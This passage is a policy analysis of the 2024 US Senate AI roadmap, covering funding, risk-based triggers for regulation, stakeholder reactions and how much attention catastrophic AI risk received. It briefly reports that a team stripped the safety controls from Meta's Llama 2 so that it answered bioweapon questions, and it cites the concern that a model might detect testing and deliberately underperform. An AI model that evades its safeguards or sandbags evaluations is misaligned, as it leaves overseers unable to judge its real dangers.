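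The roadmap also did not divide the money among its priorities. It listed twelve outside defence without an amount for any of them, whereas the commission had given a separate amount for each of its smaller proposals, down to $25 million for AI testing facilities at NIST. One item in the roadmap covers NIST's AI testing, the new AI Safety Institute and overdue work on NIST's buildings, so an appropriator could have spent almost all of that item's money on construction and still followed the advice.

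The commission's $32 billion was for AI research and development, but the working group's emergency list also covers other priorities. These include unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, election security grants for local officials, and new computers for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. All of these may be worth funding, but they would have left less for research than the $32 billion figure implied.

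The commission expected part of the money to go through a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, whose budget would grow to $20 billion a year for AI and seven other technologies. The working group kept the total but did not ask for the agency. It did not discuss whether existing agencies could increase their AI spending tenfold so quickly and still spend the money well.

The roadmap gives no figure for defence, only another list of twelve priorities, from testing AI models for nuclear risks to improving military logistics. At the press conference, Schumer said the defence sum would be "probably about as large as the non-defense". A sum that size would be about four times the $8 billion a year the commission had recommended for AI research at the Defense Department.

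Rounds justified the spending by saying that China "now spends probably about 10 times more than we do on AI development", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024). The quotation includes no source for the estimate. The estimate could be true only of government spending, because private investors in the United States put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, by CSIS's count.

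CSIS argued that the government should add to the large private investment in AI because companies mostly fund late-stage research and products, while public money funds early ideas and work that no single company profits from much, such as finding out how AI models reach their answers. That argument supports spending more on such research, but it doesn't show that $32 billion is the right amount.

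### What should trigger safety rules

In its chapter on AI risks, about a page and a half long, the working group noted that experts had proposed several "risk regimes", meaning ways of deciding which AI systems need stricter rules. It encouraged committees to consider one based on what a system can do. The alternatives it mentioned were based on the computing power used in training, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and how the system is used.

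| Trigger for stricter rules | When a regulator can know it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Before training starts | Only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do |
| Number of parameters | Before training starts | An even rougher guide, since a smaller model can be the more capable one |
| Use | When someone puts the system to work | A general model has no single use |
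| Capabilities | After at least some training, through tests | Tests can miss an ability |

President Biden's October 2023 executive order set its threshold by computing power, requiring companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A rule like this is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing it has booked. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. The number of parameters is a worse guide to a model's capability. In 2022 Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on much more text.

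The European Union's AI Act mainly sorts systems by use. It bans social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behaviour, and sets stricter rules for AI in areas such as medicine, hiring and policing. Regulators who already know those fields can apply the rules, and Andrew Ng had argued for something similar at the eighth forum. But the EU also added separate provisions for general-purpose systems like ChatGPT, which suggests its lawmakers did not think sorting by use was enough.

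A capabilities-based regime regulates AI models according to the dangerous things they can do. Strict rules would apply to a small model that could help design a pathogen, but not to a huge model that is good only at predicting the weather. Melissa Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, preferred this approach. She told Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, that rules based on specific capabilities, rather than on stand-ins such as computing power, would let most work on AI and biotechnology continue "unencumbered".

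A model's capabilities are hard to measure. Rocco Casagrande's tests had already shown that a model's answers vary from one try to the next. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, since a better prompt might succeed. Regulators also can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the approach offers little protection during the early stages of training.

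The working group recognized part of this problem. It wrote that where tests can't measure capabilities directly, committees should explore "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim". Computing power is the obvious proxy, so in practice the group's regime might have started out close to the one Yoshua Bengio proposed at the eighth forum.

The group did not say which capabilities should count, how dangerous a model must be before rules apply, or what should happen to a model that reaches that threshold. Nor did it take a side between Kaplan and Bourgon on who should stop a dangerous project. The regime was also supposed to protect companies' proprietary information and allow innovation to continue, but inspectors may need to see some of that information to run a serious test.

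The roadmap is less firm than the framework that Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent the working group in April 2024. That framework proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and release of the most advanced models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats (Senator Jack Reed's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The roadmap proposes neither an oversight body nor licences.

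Two other items in the chapter take up arguments from the forums. In one, the working group encouraged committees to investigate the difference between closed and fully open models, and the many options in between, such as releasing a model's weights but not its training data. The Washington Post wrongly reported that the roadmap "doesn't mention open source", in an article that Digital Arizona News reposted as *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*, though the group did avoid taking a side.

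The group also suggested exploring whether AI needs its own Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, electricity companies and other industries already have such centres, where members warn one another about cyberattacks and exchange information with the government. Through an AI centre, a developer that found a way to strip out its model's safety protections could warn rivals whose models had the same weakness. Membership of the existing centres is generally voluntary, and the working group did not suggest making companies report anything.

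### AGI, export controls and classified models

The working group dealt with AGI in the national security chapter, not the one on AI risks. It recognised "the significant level of uncertainty" about AGI and encouraged committees to define it with the help of experts, work out how likely it is and how large the risks would be, and base a policy on the results. It also wanted the intelligence agencies to keep monitoring adversaries' progress towards AGI.

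This order could delay a policy indefinitely, though it makes sense in principle because a law needs a definition. The guests at the eighth forum had not come close to agreeing on p(doom), and nothing suggests that a Senate committee would have found it easier. Congress could instead have chosen precautions that are useful whether AGI is near or far, such as better security for model weights, while the debate about likelihood continued.

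The working group asked committees to develop a framework for deciding "when, or if" the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Models are harder to control than chips because they are files, which people abroad can download once a company has published the weights.

The working group encouraged committees to look into security mechanisms built into chips. These might report which country a chip is in, or stop it from working for an unauthorised buyer. Bourgon's proposed registry of advanced chips rested on a similar idea. The group asked only whether the mechanisms were feasible and whether BIS needed new powers.

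The roadmap's most drastic idea, a single item near the end of this chapter, is a framework for determining when an AI system would pose "such a grave risk to national security" in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The working group suggested following the Energy Department's treatment of Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons. Such information is generally secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company.

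Classifying AI in this way could go further than the licences some guests had requested. Under a licence, a company can sell a model once it has met the conditions, but a company whose model was classified after training might be unable to sell it to the public, publish research on it, or let employees without security clearance work on it. Classification would also be useless for a model whose weights were already online. The group did not discuss these consequences, or how classification would fit with its aim of speeding up American innovation.

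The chapter's other recommendations are more modest. The working group asked committees to assess whether to write parts of the Pentagon's policy on fully autonomous weapons into law. It asked defence and intelligence agencies to work with developers to keep language models from leaking or reconstructing classified information. It accepted that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons and referred committees to two expert commissions for remedies. The chapter also covers the use of AI to manage space debris.

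### One sentence on testing

Some of these items required little. For example, the working group encouraged the relevant committees to "develop an analytical framework" setting out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" to evaluate AI models before deployment.

The sentence is addressed to committees, but it names none and sets no deadline. Commerce would be the most likely, but Armed Services or Homeland Security could also claim the subject, and each could reasonably leave it to the others. The committee that took it up would write a framework analyzing when a testing requirement might be justified, not a bill imposing one.

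The sentence requires nothing of companies, so a developer could have released an untested model without going against it. Elsewhere in the chapter, the group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards", but it did not say which standards it meant or who would check.

Before this sentence could lead to a compulsory test, a committee would have to write the framework, a senator would have to turn it into a bill, the Senate and the House would have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it. An agency would then have to decide what the test should contain, who should run it and what counts as failing. In September 2026, more than two years after the roadmap, senators were still drafting a bipartisan bill on AI safety, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Schumer's first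 outline, in April 2023, had been firmer on testing.

### "Consider", "explore" and "develop"

The working group did not define the verbs it used, but they differ a good deal in what a committee would have to do to comply. The firmest items name a bill to pass, such as the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared access to computing power and data. A committee asked to "develop legislation", as the group wanted for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, would have to write a bill. One asked to "consider legislation" could discuss the idea, reject it, and still have done what the senators suggested. For the information-sharing centre, the group asked committees only to "explore whether there is a need", which leaves open whether there is a problem to solve.

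How much "develop" asks for depends on what follows it, even though the word sounds stronger than "consider". Developing legislation means writing a bill, but a framework is a document that may or may not lead to one. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, sorted the main recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study, and put the frameworks for export controls and classified models in the last group.

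The working group encouraged committees only to "consider legislation to ban" social scoring. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, overstated this when it wrote that the roadmap "explicitly calls for a ban." IAPP was more careful about the document as a whole, counting 32 uses of the word "legislation" and finding that explicit calls for guardrails were rare. The group used firmer language about AI systems the federal government buys, writing that the government "must ensure appropriate testing" of them.

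Young defended the roadmap as having "a high level of specificity" for a document of its size and scope. He also told reporters, "Where vagueness was required to come to an agreement, we embrace vagueness." Both remarks are partly right. Two Democrats and two Republicans could agree on things to fund, so the innovation chapter names bills, agencies and programmes, though it doesn't give their costs. The language is vaguest on liability, copyright, open models and compulsory testing, where the forum guests had disagreed most.

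Bipartisan agreement mattered because of the filibuster, and Rounds and Young probably would not have signed a more specific document. But the roadmap did not indicate whether the two would vote for a bill on compulsory testing, which a committee chair drafting one needed to know.

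## How industry, civil-rights groups and AI-safety advocates judged the roadmap

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), published the day after the roadmap came out, collected statements from twenty scholars and leaders of organisations. It described civil society's reaction as "almost uniformly negative", with some exceptions. Most contributors came from civil society, so the collection is a better guide to the arguments than to the balance of opinion. Trade associations and AI-safety groups responded more favourably, mostly on their own websites.

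### Praise for what was missing

Industry groups liked the roadmap partly for what the senators had left out. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a centre-left coalition of technology companies, was glad it contained no "AI scaremongering" and no call for a "one-size-fits-all federal agency". He called it a strong start with many details to fill in. The group was more immediately worried about state legislation. Its *Framework offers regulatory approach, pushes committees to develop detailed policy* contrasted the roadmap with a Colorado AI bill, which the group had asked the governor a day earlier to veto, and with bills it was fighting in California.

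Arvind Krishna of IBM, who had argued against licences at the first forum, said his company would "help bring this roadmap to life". SIIA, a software industry association, welcomed the preference for sector-specific guardrails. Richards found that many recommendations matched what the US Chamber of Commerce had long wanted, including money for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.

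These groups could point to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's principle that existing laws apply to AI, with new requirements added only case by case. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, made the argument most fully in *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap* (2024). He wrote that existing laws already cover most of the behaviour that worries policymakers, so Congress should enforce those laws first, adjust them if necessary, and write AI-specific laws only as a last resort.

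Hodan Omaar, who had spoken at the eighth forum, responded for the Center for Data Innovation. She thought the United States was avoiding the mistake of the European Union, which had regulated strictly and now worried about catching up. She also argued that not every concern about AI calls for regulation, citing a bill the House had recently passed that addresses privacy by supporting privacy-enhancing technologies, without restricting anyone. But she thought the working group relied too heavily on research money, and she wanted a national plan for adoption because people benefit from AI only when hospitals, schools and agencies use it.

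### Objections from the free-market side

Other opponents of heavy regulation disliked the spending. Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* expressed relief that the senators had not copied the EU's AI Act, but questioned the need for $32 billion a year when Goldman Sachs expected private spending on AI to reach $200 billion worldwide by 2025. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board called the plan a pork barrel (spending that politicians direct to favoured recipients) and cited a Goldman estimate of $82 billion in American private investment for the following year, more than twice China's. The board also asked why Washington needed to subsidise a technology that Schumer said was changing too quickly to regulate easily.

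Londoño approved of some of the spending, such as funds to modernise government data systems, because it might save taxpayers more later. For private research, he preferred a tax change that would let companies deduct the full cost in the year they spent the money, instead of over several years as the law then required. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent $1 million on programmers had made no profit, but it could still owe tax because only part of the cost was deductible that year.

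The same people disagreed about whether warnings of catastrophe had influenced the senators. Londoño thought they had moved away from the "apocalyptic narrative". Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, liked the plans to train workers and measure AI's economic effects, but thought several provisions served "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". He objected to possible export controls on AI and to the idea of classifying powerful systems the way the government classifies nuclear secrets.

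The roadmap's tone is optimistic, as Londoño said, but Mittelsteadt read it more carefully and pointed out that classification could stop a company from selling its best model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute was pleased that the senators had not moved against open-source AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, replied in his long commentary *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* that this was true only if one ignored the roadmap's implications. A developer can't publish the weights of a model that the government has classified or barred from export.

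In *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also welcomed that the roadmap left out a broad AI agency and compulsory licences and audits. It saw this as a sensible change since the forums began, but added that the roadmap showed how little consensus there was on governing AI.

### Bias, surveillance and workers

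Civil-rights groups thought the working group had made its firmest commitments to industry and defence. EPIC's *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024) called the document a roadmap for developing AI, not for regulating it. Alondra Nelson, who had spoken at the second forum, saw some value in early bipartisan agreement, but thought the senators had begun where attempts at landmark legislation often end, with a text "whittled down by compromise".

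Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian complained that the senators had not built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which they had helped to write, or on what federal agencies had done since. Venkatasubramanian also objected that the roadmap favoured narrow technical research, when participants had repeatedly asked for broad study of how AI systems affect the people and institutions around them. He thought it telling that the roadmap's admirers were "implacably opposed to any kind of AI governance". That was too sweeping, since the digital-rights group Access Now praised its support for a strong privacy law and the consumer group Public Knowledge praised its attention to discrimination and deepfakes, although both wanted much more.

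Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. He thought companies would take such weak language to mean that senators cared more about deepfake adverts against politicians than about people losing jobs, homes or loans. The count is a crude measure, because the working group also mentioned antidiscrimination law and wanted legislation to make lenders use "accurate and representative data", which is a remedy for bias. But Overton's point holds for jobs, since the workforce chapter has no item on biased hiring software, an example Schumer himself had used in June 2023.

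The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) singled out a sentence in which the senators acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". Disparate impact occurs when a rule or system that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Cody Venzke, an ACLU lawyer, responded with the example of tenant-screening software, which can attach a criminal or eviction record to the wrong person because two people have similar names. These errors affect Black and Latino applicants most. The roadmap's next sentence, which Venzke did not quote, does little to answer the complaint. It encourages committees to explore how AI affects different parts of the population "both positively and negatively".

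The tenant example also shows a weakness in the industry argument about existing law. Housing discrimination is already illegal, but applicants can't challenge a decision if they don't know that software made it or what record it used. Venzke therefore wanted the law to require notice, audits, a human alternative, and the withdrawal of systems whose harms can't be fixed. The working group partly addressed the problem by asking committees to ensure that regulators can get the information they need to enforce existing law. That would help an agency already investigating, but not an applicant who had no reason to complain to one.

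Venzke noted that the senators wanted more money for national-security AI but almost nothing that would compel safeguards on watchlists, border searches of travellers or the use of lethal force. Janet Haven of Data & Society, another speaker at the eighth forum, said the public had received a "warmed-over white paper" when it needed protections for workers and consumers.

### The shadow report

On 20 May 2024, thirteen organisations published an alternative to the roadmap, endorsed by many more groups and academics. The thirteen included AI Now, EPIC, the racial-justice group Color of Change, and Just Futures Law, which works on immigration. They put it together in a few days in a shared online document. They declined to analyse the roadmap in depth because they considered it "futile to engage" with the product of a process that had favoured companies. Their report, titled *Put the Public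 in the Driver's Seat* (2024) in Friends of the Earth's copy, instead sets out eleven areas for binding law and lists 206 articles, books and reports as evidence.

Its contributors wanted to change who has to prove what. A company or public agency would have to show that an AI system is beneficial before using it, and affected people would have a way to contest it. Technical audits would not be enough, partly because auditors who depend on the industry for work may go easy on it. Some of the other proposals were:

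- **Immigration:** suspend AI in policing and immigration enforcement until it meets essential safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security was already adopting the technology, and it decides whom to detain or deport.
- **Work:** give employees a right to see the data their employers collect on them and to use it in collective bargaining.
- **Privacy:** limit the data that companies may collect, and their reuse of it to train AI.
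- **Competition:** stop dominant platforms from discriminating against businesses that depend on them, and separate the ownership of cloud computing from control of AI.
- **Climate:** make companies report the energy use, waste and pollution of their AI systems every year.
- **Poverty:** ban some high-risk uses outright, and keep a way to apply for benefits or services without AI.

The labour proposals went well beyond the roadmap's support for consultation and retraining. The contributors argued that retraining helps people who lose their jobs but not those who stay employed under constant monitoring. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United had made much the same argument at the third forum.

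The shadow report is clearer than the roadmap about what Congress should do, but it isn't a set of bills either. It has no legal definitions and seldom indicates which agency would enforce a rule. Its contributors also wrongly wrote that the senators had entirely left out AI's effects on the environment. The roadmap encouraged the federal energy statistics agency to include data centres in its voluntary surveys, though that is far short of compulsory reporting.

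The contributors did not explain how proposals to break up technology companies' power would win enough Republican votes to end a filibuster. Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change told Tech Policy Press that senators could advance racial justice and innovation together, without trading one for the other. That may be true of the policies, but it doesn't explain how they would get the votes to pass. Sarah West of AI Now said the four senators had not responded.

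### Who would receive the $32 billion

AI Now argued that public money could strengthen the companies that already dominated AI. Training or running a large model takes advanced chips and huge data centres, which only a few firms supply, so a university may end up spending a government grant on computing time from one of them. West asked "where are those dollars ultimately going to flow?" and expected most of the benefit to reach the same few companies.

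Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, criticised the senators for not even mentioning market concentration. Their proposals on competition were help for start-ups and a report on federal laws and regulations that affect companies' ability to compete, so they mostly saw government as the obstacle.

The case for the money is strongest for the National AI Research Resource. Professors without public computing power depend on companies even more, because they must either work for one or use its models on its terms. Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) described the resource as a "public option" that could reduce the concentration of power, and Public Knowledge also supported it. AI Now's objection is stronger if the government rents the computers from cloud companies than if it owns them, as it does at the Energy Department's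 national laboratories, which the roadmap listed among its priorities. Even a public supercomputer, however, depends on a few chipmakers.

Other items on the list, such as election security grants, would bring AI companies little direct benefit. Mowshowitz thought semiconductors could absorb most of the $32 billion, because the senators had asked for chip research money "as needed". The senators attached no amounts to their priorities, so nobody could show from the text whether AI Now was right. That was a reason to demand conditions before Congress approved the money.

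The shadow report called for public funds to go beyond large generative models and to pay for tools that test companies' claims. It also called for officials to judge research proposals by their social and climate effects as well as their performance. The Future of Life Institute wanted more spending on safety research, and suggested that anyone who takes government money to build powerful models should let outside researchers probe them. The public would then get something in return even if the grant went to a large company.

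Free-market critics and AI Now both opposed giving taxpayers' money to the industry, but the free-market alternative, a full tax deduction for research, would not satisfy AI Now. The deduction is worth most to the companies that spend most on research, although it also spares start-ups from tax on profits they haven't made. It gives companies no particular reason to fund unprofitable work, such as testing for discrimination or danger.

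The two sides were closer on industrial policy than their language implied. Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press suggested to the shadow report's contributors that they and the senators had similar views on the CHIPS and Science Act and the research resource. Eledroos agreed that there was "a lot more alignment there". West was more sceptical, and wanted the government to ask whether AI was the right tool for a task before funding wider access to it.

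### Qualified approval from AI-safety advocates

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who runs the Future of Life Institute and led the 2023 pause letter, had attended the second forum. The day after the roadmap's release, Tegmark (2024) applauded the senators in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* and said it was good that they recognised the risks from AGI. He added that the United States was far behind Europe and urgently needed "commonsense regulation".

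A month later his institute explained what that meant. It wanted developers to prove, before release, that their most advanced general-purpose systems were safe. Independent auditors, employed or accredited by the government, could block a system that posed a serious unresolved risk. A company would need a licence to distribute a model that crossed any of several thresholds, such as 10^25 operations in training (a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order), 100 billion parameters, or a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities.

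The institute wanted crossing any one threshold to trigger scrutiny, so that a developer couldn't escape it by keeping one number low. The drawback is that the rule would also subject some large but harmless models to audits. The institute accepted that less capable systems should face lighter requirements.

Its other proposals filled gaps the senators had left. A central federal authority could begin inside the Commerce or Energy Department and become more independent later. The sixth forum hadn't settled who should pay for harm. Under the institute's proposal, companies that develop the most advanced systems would face strict liability, and an injured person could recover full damages from any responsible company in the supply chain, leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves. The institute also argued that Congress didn't need to agree on a definition of AGI before acting,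 because risk rises gradually with capability.

Mowshowitz went through the roadmap item by item and found it "hard not to consider this a win". He approved of judging a model by its abilities rather than its developer's stated purpose, and of the proposals on export controls, on-chip security and classification. Tyler Cowen, an economist who had spoken at the second forum, cited the roadmap in a column as evidence that the AI-safety movement was finished or at least past its peak. Cowen was thinking of the spending and the rivalry with China, while Mowshowitz was thinking of the policy ideas in the later chapters.

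Mowshowitz's optimism depended on committees taking up those ideas. He listed "requiring safety testing of frontier models before release" among the roadmap's important proposals, but the senators had asked only for a framework on when such a requirement might be justified. He knew this, and described the whole document as encouraging one group to consider "maybe someone doing something".

He worried mainly that regulators would trust tests too much. A model might fail a test but succeed after a little extra training or with better software tools. A developer might remove the skill a test measures but leave the broader ability intact. The model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. He added that the senators seemed to assume a model is dangerous only after its release, which might stop being true.

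The Center for AI Policy, another group focused on catastrophic risk, gave no such credit. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, said in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination". The group had already published a model bill that would create a government office to collect information about dangerous AI abilities and prepare to intervene. Green-Lowe thought a year was enough time to study the question.

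### Present harms against future ones

Paromita Shah, the head of Just Futures Law, told Tech Policy Press that the debate had been "stuck in a conversation about existential threats" when senators could already be holding hearings on which AI systems agencies buy and how to cancel contracts for those that don't work. Mittelsteadt also wanted less attention to apocalyptic scenarios, but he hoped to speed up the use of AI, while Shah hoped to restrain it.

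The roadmap gives limited support to the idea that one set of risks displaced the other, because neither received a binding rule. Civil-rights and AI-safety groups also wanted some of the same things. AI Now's leaders wanted to require companies to show that a product is safe before releasing it, and the Future of Life Institute made a very similar demand. The shadow report's reading list includes a paper on extreme AI risks by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and the Future of Life Institute warned of systematic discrimination as well as failures of critical infrastructure.

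The conflict is over which systems the law should cover first. A law that applied only above a threshold of computing power or dangerous abilities would miss a small program that rejects tenants, and rules for housing software would not stop a large model from helping someone make a weapon. The institute proposed to keep specialised systems under the law of their field and add a separate regime for the most advanced general ones. Congress could pass both, but senators have limited floor time and few votes to spare, so supporters of each would probably compete over which bill went first.

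Mowshowitz also pointed out that rules for the most advanced models would affect a few rich companies, whereas a duty to take "reasonable steps" to protect children, which the senators also suggested, could apply to almost any firm with an AI product. He thought small companies campaigning against catastrophic-risk bills were opposing the wrong rules.

### The senators' answer

Schumer replied to the complaints about missing bills that the roadmap was meant to inform the committees, not to produce legislation itself. He hoped the committees would write bipartisan bills that Congress could pass "before the end of the year", Frazier reported. Schumer had said similar things since June 2023. But the working group had not left everything to the committees. It gave the appropriators a figure of $32 billion and urged the Senate to pass the CREATE AI Act, so it could also have named a bill on bias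 or testing if its four members had agreed on one.

The Future of Life Institute accepted that it was normal to leave the details to committees. But it noted that the senators had formed the working group because AI doesn't fit within any one committee's jurisdiction, and that handing the subject back revived that problem. It feared that the delay would run into the November election, which could change both the Senate's priorities and its members.

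Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the work that had begun in committees but called it "slow and diffuse". She thought the test was whether the four senators would now help pass the guardrails as well as the spending. Eledroos asked why Schumer had waited until after the roadmap to call the committee chairs together and urge them to move AI bills, instead of doing so after the first forum.

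## How much attention catastrophic risk received

Critics of the roadmap disagreed over whether the senators had spent too much or too little time on warnings of catastrophe. Paromita Shah and Matt Mittelsteadt thought they had spent too much. Max Tegmark had complained after the second forum that hardly anyone would discuss the subject. Some of these claims can be checked against Schumer's prepared remarks, which his office published, and Tech Policy Press's lists of attendees.

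### One-tenth of the programme

"Guarding against doomsday scenarios" was one of the ten topics Schumer announced in June 2023, and it became the eighth of the nine forums. Its share of the hours was slightly smaller, at two of the 22 hours in the first eight forums, or 9 per cent. The first forum lasted six hours, the second and seventh lasted three each, and the other five lasted two each. Schumer (2023) explained in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement, Seventh AI Insight Forum* that the seventh was longer because its four topics were too intertwined to separate.

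Most subjects got one session, or about a tenth of the series, so the share given to catastrophic risk is weak evidence of how seriously Schumer took it. Catastrophic risk got about as much time as elections and a little more than copyright, which shared its session with transparency.

Even the eighth forum covered subjects other than catastrophe, including deepfakes and competition with China, according to Miller. Its guests included the heads of Pindrop, which detects faked voices, and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. The two-hour session allowed about seven minutes for each of its seventeen guests. Senator Bernie Sanders later held a panel on whether AI threatens the human race, with Tegmark and two Chinese researchers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, Zeng said that nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than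 people, safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

Mowshowitz estimated that existential risk was a topic for "at most a subset of the final two forums", while everyday harms and everyday benefits had three full forums each. Even that may overstate the attention it received at the ninth forum, on national security. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks, Ninth AI Insight Forum*, talked about intelligence, drones, procurement and China. None of the eight subjects Miller listed for that session was catastrophic risk, though someone may have raised it in passing. But Mowshowitz left out the first forum, where guests brought up the subject before the series' largest audience.

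### Who was listening

Miller's list of senators at the eighth forum has only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla besides the four hosts, while more than 65 senators attended the first forum.

Most of that gap is unrelated to the subject. The first forum had Musk, Zuckerberg and Gates, and attendance fell sharply at all the later ones. Miller listed five senators besides the hosts at the seventh. The fairest comparison is with the ninth, which met on the same day as the eighth. The difference there is two senators versus five, which is too small to show that senators were avoiding the topic.

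The audience figures are a better guide to what senators learned. Most senators who heard about catastrophic risk at a forum heard about it at the first one, from celebrities and campaigners who had a few minutes each. Very few heard Rocco Casagrande describe his tests of what chatbots know about biological weapons, or Yoshua Bengio explain how a system might acquire harmful goals. Their staff may have heard them, since the larger audience at that later forum included aides.

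### Counting the words

Another measure is how much Schumer and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote about catastrophic risk. The strict count below includes any passage that mentions AGI, weapons of mass destruction or AI that people can't control, or that uses a label such as "doomsday" or "existential". If only part of a sentence is about the subject, only that part counts. The wider count adds vaguer passages that a reader might connect with catastrophe. In the June speech, for example, it includes Schumer's warning that in the wrong hands "the dangers of AI could be extreme". In the roadmap, it includes the whole chapter on AI risks and the items on export controls and classified models. Schumer's opening at the eighth forum counts in full because the session was held to discuss the subject. For the second forum, the count uses his closing remarks. Totals are approximate.

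| Text | Total words | Strict count | Wider count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech of June 2023 | 3,350 | 14 | 69 |
| Openings at seven forums (first, third to seventh, ninth) | 3,800 | 23 | 23 |
| Closing remarks at the second forum | 400 | 10 | 10 |
| Opening at the eighth forum | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Roadmap's recommendations | 5,000 | 250 | 730 |

Outside the eighth forum, Schumer's prepared remarks contain 47 words on catastrophic risk out of about 7,500, or 0.6 per cent. On the wider count, there are about 100. The 14 words in his June speech are one clause about "being unable to manage this technology altogether" and the title of the forum topic.

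The 23 words on catastrophic risk in the seven opening remarks are all in one sentence, from the fourth forum. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks, Fourth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) said that people hear a lot about AI's doomsday scenarios, "but the truth is that real people are experiencing real pain" from systems already in use. He then turned to biased lending, medical data and facial recognition.

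Schumer also tended to put catastrophe at the end of a list. In June it came after job losses, misinformation and new weapons. In *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, he named job loss, bias and economic displacement before "the risk that this technology goes off the rails altogether". Catastrophe also comes last in the roadmap's introduction, the only place before the appendix where the word "doomsday" appears. The last item in a list can be the gravest or an afterthought. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, after the first forum, he spoke of bias, job losses "or even the kinds of doomsday scenarios that were mentioned in the room", and the "even" suggests he saw those scenarios as the most extreme of the possible harms.

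Word counts of prepared texts leave out anything a speaker adds, such as Schumer's request for each guest's p(doom), and they count a slogan the same as a rule. They are good evidence of what Schumer planned to talk about but weak evidence of what he privately worried about.

### What guests raised at the first two forums

At least three of the 22 guests at the first forum discussed catastrophe, though nothing in Schumer's opening had invited them to. Musk and Eric Schmidt raised existential risk, Jalonick and O'Brien reported. Musk, who had started his own AI company that summer, told reporters that the country needed "a referee". He thought the meeting might prove "very important for the future of civilization".

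The third was Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, whose warning led to the sharpest exchange of the day. Harris told the room that his team had cheaply stripped the safety controls from Meta's open model, Llama 2, and that it then responded to requests about a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. Two people familiar with the meeting anonymously described the exchange to the Washington Post, whose article the Press Herald reprinted. Meta declined to comment. Harris also discussed his criticism of Meta's model in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*.

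Harris had shown that the safeguards on an open model are easy to remove, and Zuckerberg did not dispute it. He argued that removing them makes little difference. That depends on whether the model gives an attacker more information than a search engine would, and neither is reported to have compared the two. Casagrande presented a small comparison at the eighth forum, but by then most of the senators who had heard the argument were no longer attending.

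Attendees at the first forum told the Post there was some consensus on international coordination, particularly an agency modelled on nuclear regulators, which Sam Altman had earlier recommended to Congress. Altman also told reporters that some future models might be unsuitable for open release and that "we need to evaluate the models as they go".

Deborah Raji tried to counter the idea that AI is dangerous because it might work too well for its makers to control, and talked instead about systems that work badly. For example, she said that GPT-4's good results on the entrance exam for American medical schools did not make it fit to answer patients' questions, and that developers would have to test it in a medical setting, where IBM's Watson had already failed.

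Tegmark called the second forum, on innovation, productive, but told FedScoop there was "a great unwillingness to discuss large-scale risks" and that he was the only one who really brought them up. Another guest, whom he did not name, said outright that the group shouldn't talk about these risks, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer's second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023). Tegmark may have wanted more time for the subject than any session on research funding would allow, but his description fits Schumer's closing remarks, which gave it ten words.

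### Headlines about the end of civilisation

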